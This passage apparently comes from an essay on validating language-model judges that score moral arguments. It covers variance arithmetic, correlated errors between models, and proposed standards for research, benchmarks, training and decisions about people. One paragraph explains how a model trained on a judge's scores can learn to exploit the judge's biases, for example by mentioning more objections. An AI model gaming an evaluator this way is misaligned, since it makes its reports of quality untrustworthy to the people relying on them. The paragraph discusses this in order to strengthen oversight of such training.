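Parity on average can also hide failures on clear cases. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a model judge to sort chatbots' replies to users who disagreed with them into four outcomes. The judge's kappa with a human expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two people. But when both people chose the same outcome, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. The figures come from samples of 320 and 100 replies, and differences between the samples may explain part of the contrast. The judge did much better (85.2%) on the simpler question of whether the chatbot had kept or dropped its claim. A researcher who relies on parity should therefore check the judge separately on the arguments on which the philosophers agree.

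### Five philosophers and five runs

Suppose five philosophers independently score each argument. If quality has a variance of 1 and each philosopher's error has a variance of 2, as in the running example, quality accounts for 1 / (1 + 2/5), or about 0.71, of the variance in their average score.

Now suppose a model scores each argument five times. Part of its error is the same in every run, perhaps because it always overrates fluent prose, and this part has a variance of 0.8. The rest changes from run to run and has a variance of 0.2. Two runs have both the quality and the repeated error in common, so they agree at

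(1 + 0.8) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.2) = 0.90

Averaging five runs reduces only the part that changes, from 0.2 to 0.04. Quality therefore accounts for

1 / (1 + 0.8 + 0.04) = 0.54

of the variance in the average. A researcher who put 0.90 into the Spearman-Brown formula would get a reliability of 0.98. That correctly predicts how closely another five runs would reproduce the average, but not how well the average tracks quality.

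| Scores averaged | Error variance of the average | Share of variance due to quality |
|---|---|---|
| One philosopher | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Three philosophers | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Five philosophers | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| One run of the model | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Five runs | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited runs | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Two philosophers and one run | 0.56 | 0.64 |

This model easily passes the parity test. It would correlate with each philosopher at 0.41, the figure at the start of this section. If its errors are unrelated to the philosophers', replacing one of three philosophers with the model would improve the panel from 0.60 to 0.64. But replacing all three with three runs of the model would lower the figure to 0.54. Parity is therefore a good reason to add the model to a panel, but not to replace the whole panel with it.

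The example assumes that the philosophers' errors are independent, but they may also share some. If errors common to all of them contributed 0.4 to each philosopher's error variance of 2, quality would account for only 0.58 of the variance in their average, hardly more than for the model. The researcher would not notice, because the shared errors would raise agreement between philosophers from 0.33 to 0.47.

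### Measured errors within and between models

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score student essays in Portuguese and English, at least three times each. Averaging the runs made a model's scores more stable but did not bring them up to human accuracy. On three of four sets of English essays, the models were less accurate than a second trained human marker. The study is a preprint by an independent researcher, but Sunkavalli registered the analysis before collecting the data.

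Some models are less consistent than the one in the example, where the error that changes between runs makes up a tenth of the variance in a single score. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the figure was 44.7%. Averaging several runs would help such a judge much more. A researcher can measure this variation by running the model again, but finding errors that repeat in every run requires an outside check, such as philosophers' scores or arguments with known flaws.

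Using different models may not solve the problem, because they share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Part of this overlap would appear in any group of test-takers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

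Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same problem in judges that chose the better of two responses. If n judges are about equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of r, they carry roughly as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. By the same formula, no number of judges with errors that similar could be worth more than 1/0.56, or 1.8.

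A majority vote of these three models was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than one of them alone. On a second dataset, the majority was right 68.0% of the time, less often than the average single judge (71%). Adding weaker models makes errors more independent but does not always make the verdict more accurate. A group of eleven strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges on the first dataset, yet its majority was right slightly less often (91.5%) than that of the three strong models.

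Shared errors also occur when judges apply a rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that outputs only probabilities for the permitted answers. On all seven sets of items with graded scales, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human ratings. For single turns of dialogue, weighted kappa was 0.57 between judges and 0.39 between a judge and the human ratings. A human rater's agreement with the other raters was 0.36, so these judges would roughly meet a standard of human parity while sharing a scoring pattern that the human raters did not.

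The language models also repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. Pooling the judges' verdicts did not reliably beat the best single judge. But some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where those people disagreed.

### The case for a higher standard

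The strongest reason to demand more of a model than of a philosopher is that one model may grade millions of arguments. A philosopher's random errors mostly cancel in an average. Over a thousand arguments, an error variance of 2 adds only about 0.04 points of noise to the mean. But if a model overrates arguments that appeal to consequences by 0.2 points, the average score for a collection of such arguments will be 0.2 points too high, however many it contains. If every researcher uses the same model, another study will share this error and seem to confirm the result.

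Zerilli and colleagues reject scale as a reason to treat machines differently, since a supreme court's ruling also binds a whole country. They think standards should depend on the stakes, whoever or whatever makes the decision. But the stakes are higher when a model grades millions of arguments than when a philosopher grades a hundred, so their principle supports a stricter test for the model. They also accept that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Otherwise, there would be little reason to use it except to save money and time.

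Accountability is a second reason. A philosopher who gives an argument 2 out of 7 can defend the score to its author, and a university can stop employing one who grades carelessly. A model can produce a justification too, but it may not describe what determined the score, and the threat of dismissal has no effect on a model. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people are often mistaken about their own reasons, and that we need sanctions only because human motives can lead people astray. Defenders of a double standard answer that people design algorithms and can change them far more easily than brains, so they bear more responsibility for the flaws they leave in. Whichever side is right, a student with an unfair mark needs someone who can hear an appeal and correct the mark, and the institution that uses the model has to provide that person.

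Training against the judge is a third reason, and it has no close parallel in ordinary peer review. Suppose a model writes a hundred arguments and the researcher keeps the one that a single run of the judge scores highest. With the variances above, the winner will score about 3.5 points above average, but only about 1.8 of those points will be quality, and the rest will be the judge's error. If the researcher instead chose by the average score of five philosophers, the winner's quality would be about 2.1 points above average.

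Selection still improves quality in this example, but training may not, because it changes what the model writes. If the judge gives too much credit for mentioning objections, a model trained on its scores can learn to mention more of them. Its arguments will eventually be unlike any that the researcher used to validate the judge. The original agreement figure may then be irrelevant, so philosophers have to grade new arguments during and after training.

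### Testing for consistency and bias instead

The third position is that researchers should test the model directly, because a test of agreement penalises it for catching mistakes that the philosophers missed. The score it gives an argument should stay the same when someone rewords the instructions, pads the argument with empty sentences or attributes it to a different author, and should fall when someone inserts a flaw. Few philosophers would pass all these tests, but a model need not have the same weaknesses.

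*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives an example of such a test. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims, and so knew which claims each answer contained without asking human graders. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 of them, and its errors showed two patterns that a single agreement coefficient would have hidden. It credited answers with 10.4% of the claims they lacked but missed only 0.1% of the claims they contained. Five of the 130 claims on the checklists also accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a researcher would know which lines to rewrite first.

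Zhu also warns that researchers can learn little about the judge from some popular statistics. One of them, KR-20, measures whether the items on a checklist tend to rank answers in the same order. It was 0.52 for both the model's verdicts and the correct ones, and mostly reflected how Zhu had built the answers. To learn about the judge, a researcher needs correct verdicts to compare with the judge's, or at least several wordings of its instructions.

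A model judge must do more than score consistently and without bias, since a judge that gave every argument a 4 would do both. Researchers could detect such a judge by inserting flaws into arguments and checking whether the scores fall, but this tests only for flaws they know how to insert. They can add an equivocation to a sound argument, but they can't as easily make a trivial argument profound to see whether its score rises. The judgement of philosophers is still the only available evidence of whether an argument is profound.

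Deciding what counts as bias can also require a moral judgement. Suppose a model scores arguments from duty half a point lower than arguments from consequences, though both sets are equally free of logical mistakes. A Kantian will call this bias, while a utilitarian may think the arguments from duty have weaker premises. The researcher can report the difference in scores, but cannot call it an error without taking a side.

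### When philosophers reasonably differ

Even an accurate and consistent judge can hide reasonable disagreement among graders. Suppose 60% of philosophers would pass an argument and 40% would fail it, and both groups have good reasons. A grader chosen at random would pass it 60% of the time, but a model that follows the majority would always pass it. This makes the outcome more predictable for the author, but if the model grades every argument, the minority's standard no longer affects any result. A model that predicts the average score would give a 4 both to an argument that everyone finds mediocre and to one that half of philosophers would give a 1 and the other half a 7.

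Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a similar loss of variety in hiring. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed their top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. Many of the 20% may have been unsuitable, since accurate employers would also reject the same people. But an applicant whom the models all undervalue for the same reason can be rejected by every employer. An unconventional moral argument could likewise be undervalued everywhere if every journal, course and benchmark used similar judges.

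Using several model judges would restore this variety only if the models differed in the ways philosophers do, and the evidence that models share errors suggests they mostly don't. Weaker models disagree more with strong ones, but their disagreements may just be mistakes. A researcher could instead instruct one model to grade as a utilitarian and then as a Kantian. To check whether this works, the researcher would have to compare each set of scores with those of real utilitarians and Kantians.

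Reporting a spread of scores is better, if the spread reflects disagreement among experts. In the worked example, scores from repeated runs of the model have a standard deviation of 0.45 points, while philosophers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. Using the spread across runs to estimate expert disagreement would therefore give a figure about three times too small. The model's confidence is also an unreliable guide, because Jev was sometimes most confident about items on which people had disagreed.

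The researcher could ask the model to predict how many philosophers out of ten would give each score, and check the predictions against a panel. Thelwall and Yang's failed attempt to get probabilities from ChatGPT is a reason for caution. Accurate predictions could show which arguments are contested, but people would still have to decide how to combine the competing standards into a student's mark or a score for training.

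### The evidence to demand for each use

When researchers compare how well two models write moral arguments, the judge's general severity matters little because it affects both sets of arguments equally. Parity is a reasonable minimum for this use if philosophers also grade part of the material. The other three uses require a higher standard because the model typically works alone.

In a benchmark ranking, the judge may be related to the models it ranks. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports that a related problem can arise when a model helps to choose the items for tests built from pairs of nearly identical sentences. Small differences in rank may also be noise. *MÖVE* (2026), which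 presents a benchmark for the German public sector, recommends reading its ranking as broad tiers because the uncertainty from rerunning the judge was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models.

How harshly a model grades matters a great deal when its scores are used to make decisions about people. The models in Sunkavalli's study had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. New versions of a model shifted scores by up to 133 points, which a school could mistake for a change in its students' ability. Calibrating the scores against 30 to 100 essays marked by people removed most of the error that calibration can remove, and the worst rate of wrongful fails fell from 56% to 10%. Rescoring 20 essays after each update detected four of the five version changes.

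The table applies the three positions to each use. Its entries are proposals, since researchers have not agreed on any such list.

| Use | Parity | Higher standard | Different standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research comparison | Agreement with at least three philosophers as high as theirs with each other, on arguments from the same collections | Closer agreement with the philosophers' average than one philosopher achieves, and the same result from a human-graded sample | The same conclusion under reworded instructions, and no change in score from padding |
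| Benchmark ranking | As above, for each competing model's arguments separately | Human checks of close ranks, and judges from companies with no model in the ranking | Stable ranks across runs and wordings, with ties reported as ties |
| Training signal | Agreement at the human level on arguments written before training | Repeated human grading of new arguments during and after training, including the highest-scoring ones | Detection of planted flaws in arguments written to win high scores |
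| Decisions about people | Agreement at the human level, including at the pass mark | Lower rates of wrongful passes and fails than human graders, a named person who hears appeals, and a fresh check after every model update | Equal scores for matched arguments that differ only in the author's background or the conclusion defended |
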